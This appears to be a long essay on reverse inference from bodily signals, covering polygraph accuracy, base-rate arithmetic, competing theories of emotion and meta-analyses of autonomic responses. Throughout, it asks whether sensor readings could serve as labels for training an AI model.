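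By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. The ratio was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide, so the smaller region was more informative. These figures depend on which experiments entered the database and on its coarse categories, such as "language" and "attention", which may not match how the mind is organised. A dataset of bodily recordings that labels every moment "stressed" or "not stressed" has the same weakness.

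Poldrack considered reverse inference a useful source of hypotheses and a weak form of evidence, and he pointed out that inferences from behaviour have the same structure. Ordinary preference labels also depend on such an inference, because a rater's click is only a signal of which answer they prefer, and a tired rater may click at random. Clicks probably have a much higher likelihood ratio than palm sweat, which is the argument for using them.

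### Comparing stated hypotheses

Several philosophers replied that researchers often don't need to know the probability that a mental process occurred and can compare hypotheses instead. Calzavarini and Cevolani report in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed leaving out prior probabilities and asking which hypothesis makes the observed activity more likely.

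*There and Up Again* (Del Pinal and Nathan, 2013) shows how brain activity can help identify a mental state. People usually want more money for something they own than they would give up to get it. In one experiment, owners of a coffee mug asked for a median of $7.12, while people choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. This may be because parting with a possession is distressing, or because ownership makes the mug look better. Other studies had associated distress with the insula and attraction to products with the nucleus accumbens. When researchers scanned people who were buying and selling goods such as iPods, the insula was more active during selling, especially in people who showed the effect strongly, but the nucleus accumbens was not. This favours the distress explanation, even though the insula has many other functions, as long as the rival explanation doesn't predict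 the same insula activity.

The argument is sound, but it shows only which of the listed hypotheses fits better, and that hypothesis may still be wrong. A 2015 study claimed that a brain region called the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain, after comparing pain mainly with executive processing, conflict and salience. Calzavarini and Cevolani recount that one critic, Tal Yarkoni, who had created the database behind the study, objected that pain had outperformed only three other groups of terms.

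The psychologist Florian Hutzler defended reverse inference by calculating the probabilities within a single known task. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis but replied that researchers rarely use the method that way and mostly turn to it in tasks where they don't know what to expect. A developer who puts sensors on people chatting freely with an assistant doesn't know what to expect either.

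Researchers can sometimes learn from a signal without identifying the mental state behind it. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, argues that if two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the difference supports a theory that the conditions involve different mental processes, regardless of which regions are active. A developer could similarly compare the bodily responses to two versions of an assistant, but would still have to decide which pattern of response to reward.

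### A reading compared with three emotions

The weight of a bodily reading depends heavily on the alternatives. In their meta-analysis, Siegel and colleagues estimated mean skin conductance changes of 0.61 for fear, 0.50 for happiness and 0.15 for neutral conditions, in units of standard deviations. Assume that individual readings in each state follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution around these means with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio for a reading x between states with means μ₁ and μ₂ is then

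exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)(x − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2)].

For a reading of 1, the likelihood ratio for fear against happiness is exp(0.11 × 0.445), or about 1.05 to 1. For fear against the neutral state, it is exp(0.46 × 0.62), or about 1.33 to 1. If all three states were equally likely beforehand, the reading raises the probability of fear from 33% to 37% and that of happiness to 35%, and lowers that of the neutral state to 28%.

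A more extreme reading does not help much. Fewer than one frightened person in a hundred would reach a reading of 3, and even that favours fear over happiness by only 1.3 to 1. Averaging can work, but a developer would need about 380 independent readings of someone in the same state to reach odds of 10 to 1 for fear over happiness, compared with about 22 for fear over neutral. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* notes that skin conductance is more specific to arousal than to valence, which would explain the difference.

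This calculation is only an illustration, because the unit used for published average effects may differ from the spread of single readings. If single readings had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, a reading of 1 would favour fear over happiness by about 1.2 to 1 and over a neutral state by about 3.1 to 1. The sensor would then be fairly good at distinguishing fear from a neutral state but still poor at distinguishing it from happiness.

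### When harm is rare

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's replies are harmful and that a detector is right 70% of the time on harmful and harmless replies alike. Out of 1,000 replies:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Harmless | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 308 | 692 | 1,000 |

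Only 14 of the 308 alarms, under 5%, are true. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so an alarm raises the odds of harm from 1:49 to about 1:21. For half of the alarms to be true, the ratio would have to be 49, so a detector that still caught 70% of harmful replies could raise false alarms on at most about 1.4% of harmless ones.

These alarms would make poor harm labels, but they could still save reviewers work. If people reviewed only the 308 flagged replies, they would find 14 of the 20 harmful ones while reading less than a third of the total. Training on the alarms could also work, but only if the 294 false ones were spread randomly rather than concentrated on, say, exciting stories.

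### The polygraph

Lie detection has relied on reverse inference from the body for about a century. A polygraph usually records breathing, skin conductance and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Faunce (2018) identifies the comparison question technique as the basis of the classical test. The examiner asks about the crime ("Did you take the money from the safe?") and about common misdeeds ("Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?"). In theory, a guilty person reacts more to the question about the crime, while an innocent person worries more about the other one. But an innocent person who fears a false accusation may react like a guilty one.

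The most thorough assessment of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* plots the results of 52 laboratory datasets against curves with accuracy indices of 0.81 and 0.91. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller's, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The results show that polygraph charts correlate with deception, at least among people who have not trained to beat the test.

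The National Research Council doubted that these results carry over to real investigations. Volunteers in a mock crime risk little if they fail. Polygraph examiners claimed that the test works better on people with more to lose, but the Council found neither a convincing theory nor clear evidence for this.

Screening employees is even harder, because the examiner is not investigating a particular event. The examiner may ask whether someone ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and the employee may not know what counts. As the National Research Council observed, people may then believe they are lying when their answer is true, or believe they are telling the truth when it is false.

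The Council also worked through the arithmetic of rarity. It imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, who take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The examiners can set the threshold to catch most of the spies or to spare most of the loyal employees:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies among all who fail | Likelihood ratio of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient towards false alarms | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 5 |
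| Strict about false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 51 |

The strict threshold makes a failed test about ten times as informative, but eight of the ten spies pass. No threshold avoids this trade-off for a given test. A company that used a bodily signal to detect harmful replies would also have to choose between penalising many good replies and missing most of the bad ones.

The US Department of Energy later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it raises the proportion of true alarms only if spies are more common among the people still tested.

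Later research has not settled how accurate the test is. Its proponents now claim an accuracy of 90% or more. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique (2019)* reviewed the work published since the Council's report and found that its quality had changed little. It concluded that the report's main findings still stood, namely that the test does better than chance but nobody knows its error rate. *Lie Detection*, a broader review, found that physiological methods detect lies better than people reading nonverbal cues do, but that detection rates remain well below the legal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

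Polygraph accuracy is uncertain partly because researchers seldom know who lied. Many field studies rely on confessions, which examiners often obtain by questioning people who have just failed the test. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph that is no better than a coin toss. Fifty fail, and 20 of those confess under questioning. The 50 who pass are not questioned. A study that counts only suspects whose guilt was confirmed by a confession would include just those 20, so the polygraph would appear to detect every guilty suspect. A developer could make the same mistake by asking users whether a reply upset them only after the sensor had signalled distress. To find distress that the sensor missed, the developer would also need to ask at random moments when it showed nothing.

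### Knowing the stimulus

The same sensors become more informative when the examiner controls what the person perceives. In the concealed information test, an alternative to the comparison question technique, a suspect hears several possible answers to a question about the crime, such as five sums of money, only one of which was stolen. An innocent suspect has no reason to react most strongly to the right answer. If they are equally likely to react most to any of five options, they would react most to the right one on at least four of six such questions only about 1.7% of the time. The examiner can therefore estimate the false alarm rate before the test begins. The method requires facts that only the culprit would know, so it can't replace general screening.

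A developer could borrow this design by showing users, in random order, several versions of a reply that differ in one sentence. A stronger reaction to one version would suggest that the sentence caused it, but would not show whether the reaction was good or bad.

When experimenters know the stimulus, they can also use skin responses to detect something that people cannot report. Cacioppo and colleagues describe an experiment in which familiar faces, such as those of famous politicians and actors, produced larger skin conductance responses than unfamiliar ones. A later study used the same procedure with people who have prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces they once knew. Their skin responses were also larger for the familiar faces, although they were not aware of recognising them. The inference worked because the experimenters knew which faces were familiar and followed a procedure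 they had already tested. In other experiments, new or unusual stimuli produced larger responses than familiar ones, so a larger response alone could have meant that a face was unfamiliar.

Context strengthens an inference by narrowing the possible explanations and changing the prior odds, but the more it reveals, the less a sensor can add. If the text of a reply indicates a 90% chance that it is harmful, an alarm from the detector that is right 70% of the time raises that chance to 95%, and no alarm lowers it to 79%. A developer who labels each reply with the likelier answer would call it harmful in both cases. The detector can change a label only when the probability of harm based on the text alone is between 30% and 70%.

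The sensor could still help where the text doesn't settle how the user feels, such as when a joke that most people enjoy hurts a particular user. To test this, a developer can compare a model that reads only the conversation with one that also receives the bodily signal. If both predict users' later complaints equally well, the sensor has added nothing to that prediction, even if its readings correlate with the complaints.

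## What two theories of emotion predict about the body

Whether a sensor could recognise fear in anyone, anywhere, depends partly on whether fear always produces the same bodily response. If it does, better sensors and more data should eventually make that response detectable. If the response varies with the situation, there may be no single pattern to find. Psychologists have argued about this since the nineteenth century.

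### James and Cannon

In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that the sight of a bear sets off running and a pounding heart, and that fear is the feeling of those changes rather than their cause. Friedman (2010), in *Feelings and the body*, sets out James's main argument, a thought experiment in which the racing heart and unsettled stomach are taken away from fear and only a cold judgement of danger remains. If James is right, fear and anger must change the body in different ways, or people could not feel the difference. He therefore applied the theory only to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, anger and grief.

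The physiologist Walter Cannon disagreed with James. He cut sympathetic sensory nerves in cats and found that they still hissed and raised their fur when provoked. This is weak evidence against James, because the cats showed emotional behaviour, while James's claim was about feeling. Cannon also argued that the body mobilises in the same way for fighting and fleeing, and that the internal organs react too slowly and have too few sensory nerves to produce sudden feelings.

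The claim that fight and flight look alike inside the body was easier to test. In 1953 the psychophysiologist Albert Ax staged laboratory situations that frightened or angered people and recorded different autonomic patterns for the two emotions. Critics have faulted his methods, but later researchers adopted his basic design of inducing emotions while recording several bodily signals at once.

### The basic-emotion view

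According to the basic-emotion view, whose best-known proponents include the psychologists Paul Ekman and Robert Levenson, emotions evolved to solve problems that human ancestors faced repeatedly. An animal that had to work out how to respond to each predator would not survive long, so natural selection favoured ready-made responses that prepare the whole body at once, for flight in fear and for attack in anger.

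*Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (Celeghin, Diano and colleagues, 2017) lists eleven features that Ekman ascribed to basic emotions, including universal facial signals, typical triggers, rapid onset, short duration and characteristic physiology. Levenson's *The Autonomic Nervous System and Emotion* (2014) discusses specificity and "coherence", which means that autonomic activity, facial expression and feeling change together during an emotion. A developer needs both, since a sensor can replace a person's report only if the body and the feeling change together.

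The theory allows episodes of fear to differ. Barrett and Westlin (2021), who reject the theory, explain this in *Emotion Measurement* by comparing emotions to fingerprints. A fingertip leaves a slightly different mark each time, depending on pressure, sweat and surface, but its ridges stay the same. Similarly, in the theory, people may suppress an emotion or follow social rules about showing it, which blurs the underlying pattern but doesn't remove it.

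Basic emotion theory also allows fear and anger to share a signal, such as a faster heartbeat, as long as some other measure separates them. Celeghin and colleagues defend the theory similarly, arguing that two emotions may share a brain region but involve different networks.

### The 1983 experiment

The study that revived interest in this idea, *Autonomic Nervous System Activity Distinguishes among Emotions* (Ekman, Levenson and Friesen, 1983), had only sixteen participants. They were twelve professional actors and four scientists who studied the face, chosen in the hope that the tasks would embarrass or frustrate them less than other people. The researchers recorded heart rate, the temperature of a finger on each hand, the skin's electrical resistance and forearm muscle tension during anger, fear, sadness, disgust, surprise and happiness.

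In one task, a coach told participants which facial muscles to move, without naming an emotion. For fear, they raised their brows and pulled them together, raised their upper eyelids and stretched their lips towards their ears. They held the expression for ten seconds, and the researchers compared the readings with those from a meaningless facial movement. In the other task, participants relived an emotional memory for thirty seconds.

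Averaged over both tasks, heart rate rose by 8.0 beats per minute in anger and in fear, but by only 2.6 in happiness. Fingers warmed by about 0.1°C in anger and cooled slightly in happiness. In the facial task, two measurements sorted the six emotions into three groups:

| Rise in heart rate | Finger temperature | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Higher | Anger |
| Larger | Lower | Fear, sadness |
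| Smaller | Not needed | Happiness, disgust, surprise |

Ekman and colleagues attributed their success to conditions that earlier studies had not met. The emotion had to be strong and unmixed, so they kept a relived memory only if the participant rated the emotion at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 8 and reported no other emotion of similar strength. They recorded continuously from the start of each emotion, because measurements taken before and after can miss an emotion that lasts a few seconds. They also needed more than one measure, since heart rate alone could not separate fear from anger.

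The distinctions among negative emotions depended on these conditions. When the researchers put back all the trials they had excluded, only the distinction between negative and positive emotions remained. They reasonably took this as a reason to verify that people feel the intended emotion. But in the memory task, they had excluded 44% of the data based on what people said they felt. A developer who copied this filter would need the same kind of reports that the sensor was supposed to replace.

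Some of the results are also fragile. In the memory task, a drop in skin resistance distinguished sadness from the other emotions. The drop averaged 12.6 kilohms, with a standard error of 164.6 that Ekman and colleagues attributed to one outlying participant. The two tasks produced significantly different patterns for the same emotions. The researchers suggested that the tasks might engage different neural systems or mix emotions to different degrees. They could not rule out that participants had guessed the emotion from the instructions, though they doubted that anyone could produce such complex bodily patterns on purpose.

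Levenson later repeated the facial task with the Minangkabau people of West Sumatra, Indonesia. Mendes, in *Emotion and the Autonomic Nervous System*, reports that their heart rate and finger temperature changed less than Americans' did, but in a similar pattern. In both groups, for example, heart rate and finger temperature were higher in anger than in disgust. Levenson's team did not think this established that the pattern was universal. If the result holds, a decoder could use the same pattern in both countries but would need different thresholds.

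Levenson's own claims have been fairly modest. In a 1992 article, *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions*, he asserted only "a limited set" of differences and cited support from other laboratories for five of them. He has also suggested that researchers look where measurement is easiest. Blushing, tears and goose bumps may distinguish emotions better than heart rate does, but they are harder to record. Other researchers still make the stronger claim. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* describes functionalist theories in which each emotion lasts for seconds and has a unique autonomic pattern.

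### Schachter and Singer's adrenaline experiment

In 1962 the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer suggested almost the opposite, that bodily arousal is much the same in every emotion and that people decide what they are feeling from their circumstances.

To test this, Schachter and Singer injected people with adrenaline, which speeds up the heart. They told some participants what to expect and left others uninformed. Each participant then waited with an actor who pretended to be another participant and behaved either euphorically or angrily. According to them, uninformed participants came to share the actor's mood because they had no other explanation for their pounding hearts. Informed participants attributed their pounding hearts to the injection and did not take on the actor's mood.

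The experiment became a textbook classic, but its evidence was poor. Friedman summarises a 1967 critique, which found that the conditions had produced different levels of arousal and that the researchers knew who had received which treatment. People who received a placebo did not differ consistently from the others in how they felt. This is a serious problem for the theory, which holds that emotion requires arousal. Several attempts to replicate the findings failed, though Schachter disputed those attempts. Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) concludes that the theory never had empirical support.

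Even a clean result would have proved less than Schachter and Singer wanted, because it would have shown only that people can interpret the same artificial arousal in two ways. Natural fear and natural anger might still produce different kinds of arousal. How people construct an emotional experience, and from what information, remains "an unsolved puzzle" according to *The role of the peripheral and central adrenergic system*, a study of panic.

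Modern constructionists regard the experiment as a forerunner but do not rely on it. *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, a note accompanying the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, classes the theory behind it as a construction theory and acknowledges the failed replications. Barrett's own theory differs crucially in predicting that bodily changes vary a great deal from one emotional episode to the next.

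### The constructionist view

Barrett and the psychophysiologist Karen Quigley start from the premise that the heart and blood vessels have to support whatever a person is about to do, and people do many different things when they are angry. *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes* (Quigley and Barrett, 2014) gives several examples. Someone who is cut off in traffic may shout while slamming on the brakes, but someone criticised by a colleague in front of a group may sit very still, nod and even smile. Blood pressure may rise in one case and fall or stay level in another, depending on what the person is preparing to do.

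Their account of anger in traffic is roughly that the driver's brain uses memories of similar moments to predict what the driver will need to do, and adjusts the heart and blood vessels in advance. Signals from the road and the body then confirm or correct the prediction. The driver's knowledge of what anger is, learned from past episodes and from other people's use of the word, gives meaning to the whole episode. This all happens automatically and at the same time, so the driver simply feels angry.

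Quigley and Barrett also argue from physiology. Because sympathetic and parasympathetic changes can reinforce or cancel each other, the same emotion may speed up the heart in one study and not in another. Someone already exercising may have so little parasympathetic activity left that withdrawing it can hardly speed up the heart. A basic-emotion theorist can accept all of this and reply that it only prevents the sensor from detecting the pattern.

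The deeper disagreement is about what kind of category an emotion is. Barrett and Westlin borrow the idea of population thinking from biology. A typological thinker sees a species as a type that individual animals copy more or less well, while a population thinker sees it as a collection of varied individuals and the "typical" animal as a summary that may match none of them. Constructionists apply population thinking to anger, which they see as a collection of varied episodes. Barrett and Westlin trace both ways of thinking to Charles Darwin, who treated emotional expressions as types and species as populations.

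Barrett and Westlin compare emotions to the category of things that fly. At play, the category might include balls, kites and darts; for a traveller, aeroplanes and helicopters; in a park, birds and bees. The members share a function that matters in the situation, but they need not look alike. Similarly, episodes of anger could share a goal, such as overcoming an obstacle, without having the same heart rate.

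Barrett and Westlin regard arousal and valence as necessary but insufficient for describing an emotional episode, because a description also needs the person's goals and how the person understands the situation. On their account, a sensor that measured arousal and valence perfectly would still fail to identify the emotion. Critics often describe constructionism as the claim that emotions are nothing but arousal and valence, which would not explain how people tell typical fear from typical anger, since both are unpleasant and highly aroused. Barrett and Westlin reply that no constructionist has ever proposed such a reduction. They also hold that thoughts and memories have some arousal and valence, and that anger can be pleasant.

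### Noise, or part of the emotion?

Both sides agree that bodily responses vary within an emotion. As Siegel and colleagues put the dispute, one theory treats that variation as incidental and the other treats it as part of what the emotion is. The strict basic-emotion view has also acquired a looser version, in which each emotion has a typical pattern, or prototype, that individual episodes resemble to different degrees. The predictions below follow Barrett and Westlin, who are on the constructionist side:

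| | Basic emotions, strict version | Basic emotions, prototype version | Constructionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency within an emotion | High | Moderate | Possibly high for one person in one situation, low across people and situations |
| Specificity to an emotion | High | Moderate | Possibly high for one person in one situation, low across people and situations |
| Role of context | Distorts or hides the pattern | Makes an episode more or less typical | Helps to determine what the body does |

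An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that on the road, anger raises a person's heart rate by 12 beats per minute because they shout, and fear lowers it by 4 because they freeze. In meetings, anger lowers it by 4 because they sit still, and fear raises it by 12 because they are about to speak. If all four cases are equally common, both emotions raise heart rate by 4 beats on average, and a rise of 12 is equally likely to come from either. Software therefore can't distinguish fear from anger using heart rate alone, but it can do so every time if it also has the person's location. Averaging more recordings would help if the variation were noise, but here it removes the differences between settings that identify the emotion.

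Mendes describes an experiment she ran with a colleague that found something similar with disgust. Some participants watched videos of people with painfully twisted limbs, and others watched videos of blood, pus and vomit. Both groups chose "disgust" as the best word for what they felt, and both tensed the muscle beside the nose that is active in disgust. But the heart slowed in people who saw the injuries and sped up in people who saw the bodily fluids, and only the second group's stomach activity fell.

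A basic-emotion theorist can answer that English uses one word for two emotions. The psychophysiologist Sylvia Kreibig similarly found considerable specificity in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (2010) once she divided emotions into subtypes. Dividing them is reasonable if the number of subtypes stays small. But with each further division, the bodily pattern is tied less to an emotion and more to a situation, as constructionists predict.

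The best test would produce the same emotion in at least two contexts and compare the bodily patterns. Quigley and Barrett report that the psychologist Gerhard Stemmler did this for fear and anger and found no pattern that held regardless of context. Stemmler did not rule out that the two emotions differ reliably within a given context.

Both theories can accommodate much unfavourable evidence. When a study finds no distinctive bodily pattern for an emotion, basic-emotion theorists can blame a weak emotion, bad timing or too few sensors. Sometimes they will be right, since many emotions induced in the laboratory are mild. Constructionists can explain almost any variation after the fact, and Celeghin and colleagues complain that constructionist criticism does not always lead to new testable accounts. Quigley and Barrett do predict, however, that bodily responses will be more alike when a situation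 permits few actions, when it is familiar, and when people share a culture. They concede that researchers are still developing the statistical methods and experimental designs needed to test the theory fully.

### Positions in between

Appraisal theorists explain emotions by how a person evaluates events, such as whether something is new or helps them towards a goal. In some versions, these evaluations cause the emotion, and a particular combination should produce a characteristic response. Barrett and Westlin place such versions close to the basic-emotion view. In other versions, the evaluations only describe what the experience is like, which is closer to constructionism. A developer who favours appraisal theory might try to detect surprise or frustrated goals before anger.

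Functional theorists such as Ralph Adolphs define an emotion by what it does, so fear might be whatever state makes an animal try to escape a predator. Different neural mechanisms can produce states that serve the same function. Mendes favours looking for broader components of emotion, such as whether a person is preparing to approach or avoid something, which may show up in the body more reliably than named emotions do.

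Cacioppo and colleagues proposed a continuum on which, as Friedman describes it, some bodily responses are distinctive enough to determine which emotion a person feels, some are undifferentiated arousal that the person has to interpret, and many are ambiguous patterns in between. In *Coherence of emotional response systems*, Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues also try to reconcile two views: the "latent" view, which treats emotion as a hidden cause of bodily and other responses, and the "emergent" view, which treats emotion as arising from those responses.

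### What a decoder could learn

If the strict basic-emotion view is right, a general decoder is possible in principle. A company could record a varied group of volunteers, learn the pattern for each emotion, and use those patterns to identify emotions in strangers in new situations. Failures would be engineering problems that better sensors, longer recordings or corrections for movement might solve. Under the prototype version, a decoder would work only for episodes that are typical enough of their emotion.

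If constructionists are right, the most a company can expect is a decoder for a particular person in a particular kind of situation. Quigley and Barrett give the example of a commuter who drives alone through the same city every day. This person's anger at other drivers may produce much the same bodily response each time, so a decoder could learn it. But the response may change if the commuter's child is in the car, or if another driver's mistake is dangerous and not just annoying. Another commuter may respond differently even in the same situation.

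The two theories therefore imply very different amounts of data. To recognise five emotions in 1,000 users across 20 kinds of situation, a company might have to learn five patterns under one theory and as many as 100,000 under the other. People with similar backgrounds may respond similarly, which would reduce the larger number. Information about the situation would also help, but the software would still need examples from comparable people in comparable situations. Sensors may also be unable to detect the relevant parts of a person's history.

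A decoder that works on one dataset does not show which theory is right. Quigley and Barrett accept that software may find a bodily pattern that helps to diagnose anger, but warn against treating that pattern as the essence of anger. If the decoder also worked on new people in new situations, that would be stronger evidence for a general pattern.

Training an agent also changes the situations people are in. Suppose a taxi company builds a fear decoder from passengers in cars that brake late, then trains the cars to brake early. If the basic-emotion view is right, fear should look the same in the retrained cars, and the company can keep its decoder. If the constructionist view is right, the company would have to ask passengers again how they feel and refit the decoder whenever the driving changes enough to alter their responses.

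## What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and measures how much they disagree. If every emotion had its own bodily pattern, the pattern should be clearer in a meta-analysis than in a single experiment, because the errors of individual laboratories would partly cancel out. Psychologists have done several meta-analyses on emotion and the body since 2000, and they still argue about what the results mean.

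Researchers measure arousal in different units, such as beats per minute, microsiemens and millimetres of mercury, so meta-analysts first convert every result to a common scale, usually Cohen's d. This is the change in a measurement divided by its standard deviation. If heart rate averages 70 beats per minute at rest and 75 during an angry memory, with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even a medium effect helps little in classifying single readings. With a d of 0.5 and bell-shaped distributions, a random reading from an angry person is higher than a random resting reading only about 64% of the time.

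### Reviews from 2000 to 2010

In 2000, John Cacioppo and four coauthors combined 22 studies in a meta-analysis that later researchers have interpreted differently. In *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*, Barrett cites it as evidence that anger, sadness, fear and disgust have no distinct patterns of autonomic activity. In *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, Kreibig counts it as support for an intermediate position, because it found some reliable differences between emotions and others that depended on how the experimenters had induced the emotions.

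Its clearest result was that negative emotions produced stronger autonomic responses than positive ones, a difference more consistent than those between named emotions. Kreibig warns that the comparison was uneven because it included five negative emotions but only one positive emotion, happiness. The analysis also left out breathing and examined each measure separately, so it could have missed a pattern that spans several measures.

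Gerhard Stemmler's 2004 meta-analysis of 15 studies took on a harder case, comparing anger with fear, which are both unpleasant and high in arousal. Kreibig reports that Stemmler found considerable specificity. Siegel and colleagues describe the same analysis as showing some consistency amid substantial variation, and they point out that eight of its studies had also been in the 2000 meta-analysis. The two meta-analyses therefore don't independently confirm each other.

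Of the major syntheses, Kreibig's 2010 review of 134 publications gives the most support to the idea that emotions have distinct bodily patterns. The specificity she found depends on dividing emotions into subtypes. For example, heart rate rises in one kind of sadness and falls in another. She also argued that the nervous system is physically capable of producing such patterns. Research has shown that separate sympathetic pathways serve different organs and can act independently, whereas physiologists once thought that the sympathetic branch switched on everywhere at once.

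The review is not a meta-analysis, however. For each emotion, Kreibig gave the "modal" response, roughly the direction of change that studies most often reported. Siegel and colleagues object that she didn't define this numerically or weight studies by size. Suppose heart rate rises during pride in two studies of ten people each but doesn't change in a study of 200. The modal response is a rise, but the average change weighted by study size would be close to zero. Her review is a good source of hypotheses about which situations produce which responses, but a developer can't use it to judge how large or dependable the differences are.

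### Lench's meta-analysis and the reply

In 2011, the psychologist Heather Lench and two coauthors published a much larger meta-analysis of 687 studies. They concluded that emotions such as anger and anxiety are evolved responses that organise thought, judgement, experience, behaviour and physiology. *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*, a 2013 reply by Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, argued that the numbers did not support this conclusion.

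Averaged over all kinds of outcome, happiness differed from negative emotions by 0.68 to 0.96, while anger differed from sadness by only 0.27 and from anxiety by 0.13. Negative emotions differed even less on bodily measures. Anger and anxiety differed by 0.06 across 27 studies, anxiety and sadness by 0.11 across 20, and anger and sadness by 0.19 across 14. None of these bodily differences was statistically significant. Only self-reports consistently distinguished one negative emotion from another.

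Lindquist and colleagues also objected that Lench's team had combined all bodily measures into a single number without predicting the direction of any change. If anger raises blood pressure more than anxiety does but raises breathing rate less, averaging the two differences could give a figure near zero even though the emotions differ on both measures. This objection is sound, but it also weakens the reply, because if pooling can hide real differences, the figure of 0.06 is poor evidence that anger and anxiety feel different but produce the same bodily responses.

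### The largest test

Siegel and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by analysing each bodily measure separately. They searched English-language research published from 1950 to 2013, examined 644 studies in detail and kept 202 (204 according to their methods section). The studies included 8,443 people and provided 739 effect sizes for five emotions and for neutral conditions. All of them took place in laboratories, tested adults with no clinical diagnosis, and compared bodily measurements during an emotion with the same people's resting baseline.

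One experiment often contributes several results, such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating in the same people. Treating these as independent would exaggerate the amount of evidence, so Siegel and colleagues used a multilevel model. For outcome j in study k, it is

effect_jk = β₀ + V_k + U_jk + e_jk.

Here β₀ is the overall average, V_k is how far the whole study departs from that average, U_jk is how far one outcome departs from the rest of its study, and e_jk is the chance error from testing a limited number of people. The model gives larger studies more weight. Siegel and colleagues fitted it separately for each emotion and estimated the average change in each bodily measure. The table shows three of these averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no average change.

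| State | Heart rate | Skin conductance responses | HRV (high-frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 (0.39 to 0.66) | 0.45 (0.12 to 0.92) | −0.18 (−0.52 to 0.16) |
| Fear | 0.49 (0.23 to 0.76) | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.03) | 0.45 (−0.11 to 1.06) |
| Sadness | 0.36 (0.03 to 0.69) | 0.45 (0.12 to 0.92) | −0.02 (−0.56 to 0.51) |
| Happiness | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.52) | 0.50 (0.12 to 0.89) | 0.19 (−0.17 to 0.55) |
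| Neutral | 0.21 (−0.01 to 0.43) | 0.15 (−0.16 to 0.46) | −0.09 (−0.52 to 0.35) |
| Disgust | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.28) | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.82) | 0.09 (−0.26 to 0.44) |

Heart rate distinguishes some emotions on average. It rises clearly more in anger than in disgust, and the order of the averages matches the order in the 1983 experiment by Ekman's team. But the average increases for anger and fear are almost identical, and the intervals for sadness and happiness overlap almost completely. Skin conductance responses increase by a similar amount in all five emotions. Heart rate variability shows no significant average change in any of them, although each of those estimates rests on only four to nine effect sizes.

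The sadness row may contain misprints. The article gives the same figures for heart rate and diastolic blood pressure in sadness, although one average is based on 32 effect sizes and the other on nine. It also gives the same figures for skin conductance responses in sadness and in anger.

The neutral row shows that almost any laboratory task can change the body a little. Systolic blood pressure rose significantly even in neutral conditions (d = 0.32). Heart rate rose during happiness (d = 0.33), but it also rose during neutral tasks (d = 0.21). A developer who compares a user's heart rate during a conversation with their heart rate at rest may mostly be measuring the effect of having a conversation.

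Some other measures looked more promising. Breathing rate rose by 1.47 in anger, compared with 0.47 in happiness and 0.41 in sadness, and the interval for anger does not overlap the other two. But breathing rate also rose by 0.91 in fear, and the estimate for anger came from only 109 people. Skin conductance level, the slow component of the sweat signal, rose most in happiness (0.35) and did not change significantly in anger or fear. A company that treated a high level as a sign of distress might train its assistant to avoid making people happy.

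### Why the studies disagree

An average is a poor guide to the next case if the results behind it differ widely. Results always vary somewhat because each study tests a limited number of people. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond what these chance differences between samples would explain.

A common test for it uses Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances of the results from their weighted average, counting precise results more heavily. If chance were the only cause of disagreement, Q would be close to the number of results minus one. For heart rate in anger there were 86 results, so Q should have been about 85, but it was 243. The statistic I² expresses the excess as a share of the total:

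I² = (243 − 85) / 243 ≈ 65%.

About two-thirds of the variation between those results therefore reflects real differences rather than chance. For heart rate, the share was 83% in fear, 46% in sadness and 34% in happiness.

Siegel and colleagues give different summary figures in their abstract and in the body of their article. In the abstract, they report that 59.4% of the averages showed an increase and 54% had at least moderate heterogeneity, compared with 62.8% and 45.7% in the body. Their table of results supports the abstract. Of the 37 averages in the table based on more than four effect sizes, 22 (59%) show a significant change and 20 (54%) have an I² above 30%.

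In the multilevel model, differences between studies accounted for about 53% of the variance in a typical result for anger, differences between outcomes in the same study for 9%, and chance for 38%. In neutral conditions, differences between studies accounted for only 15%. So laboratories disagree much more about the body's response in anger than in neutral conditions, where they mostly agree. Differences in equipment alone would not explain this, since they should affect both conditions.

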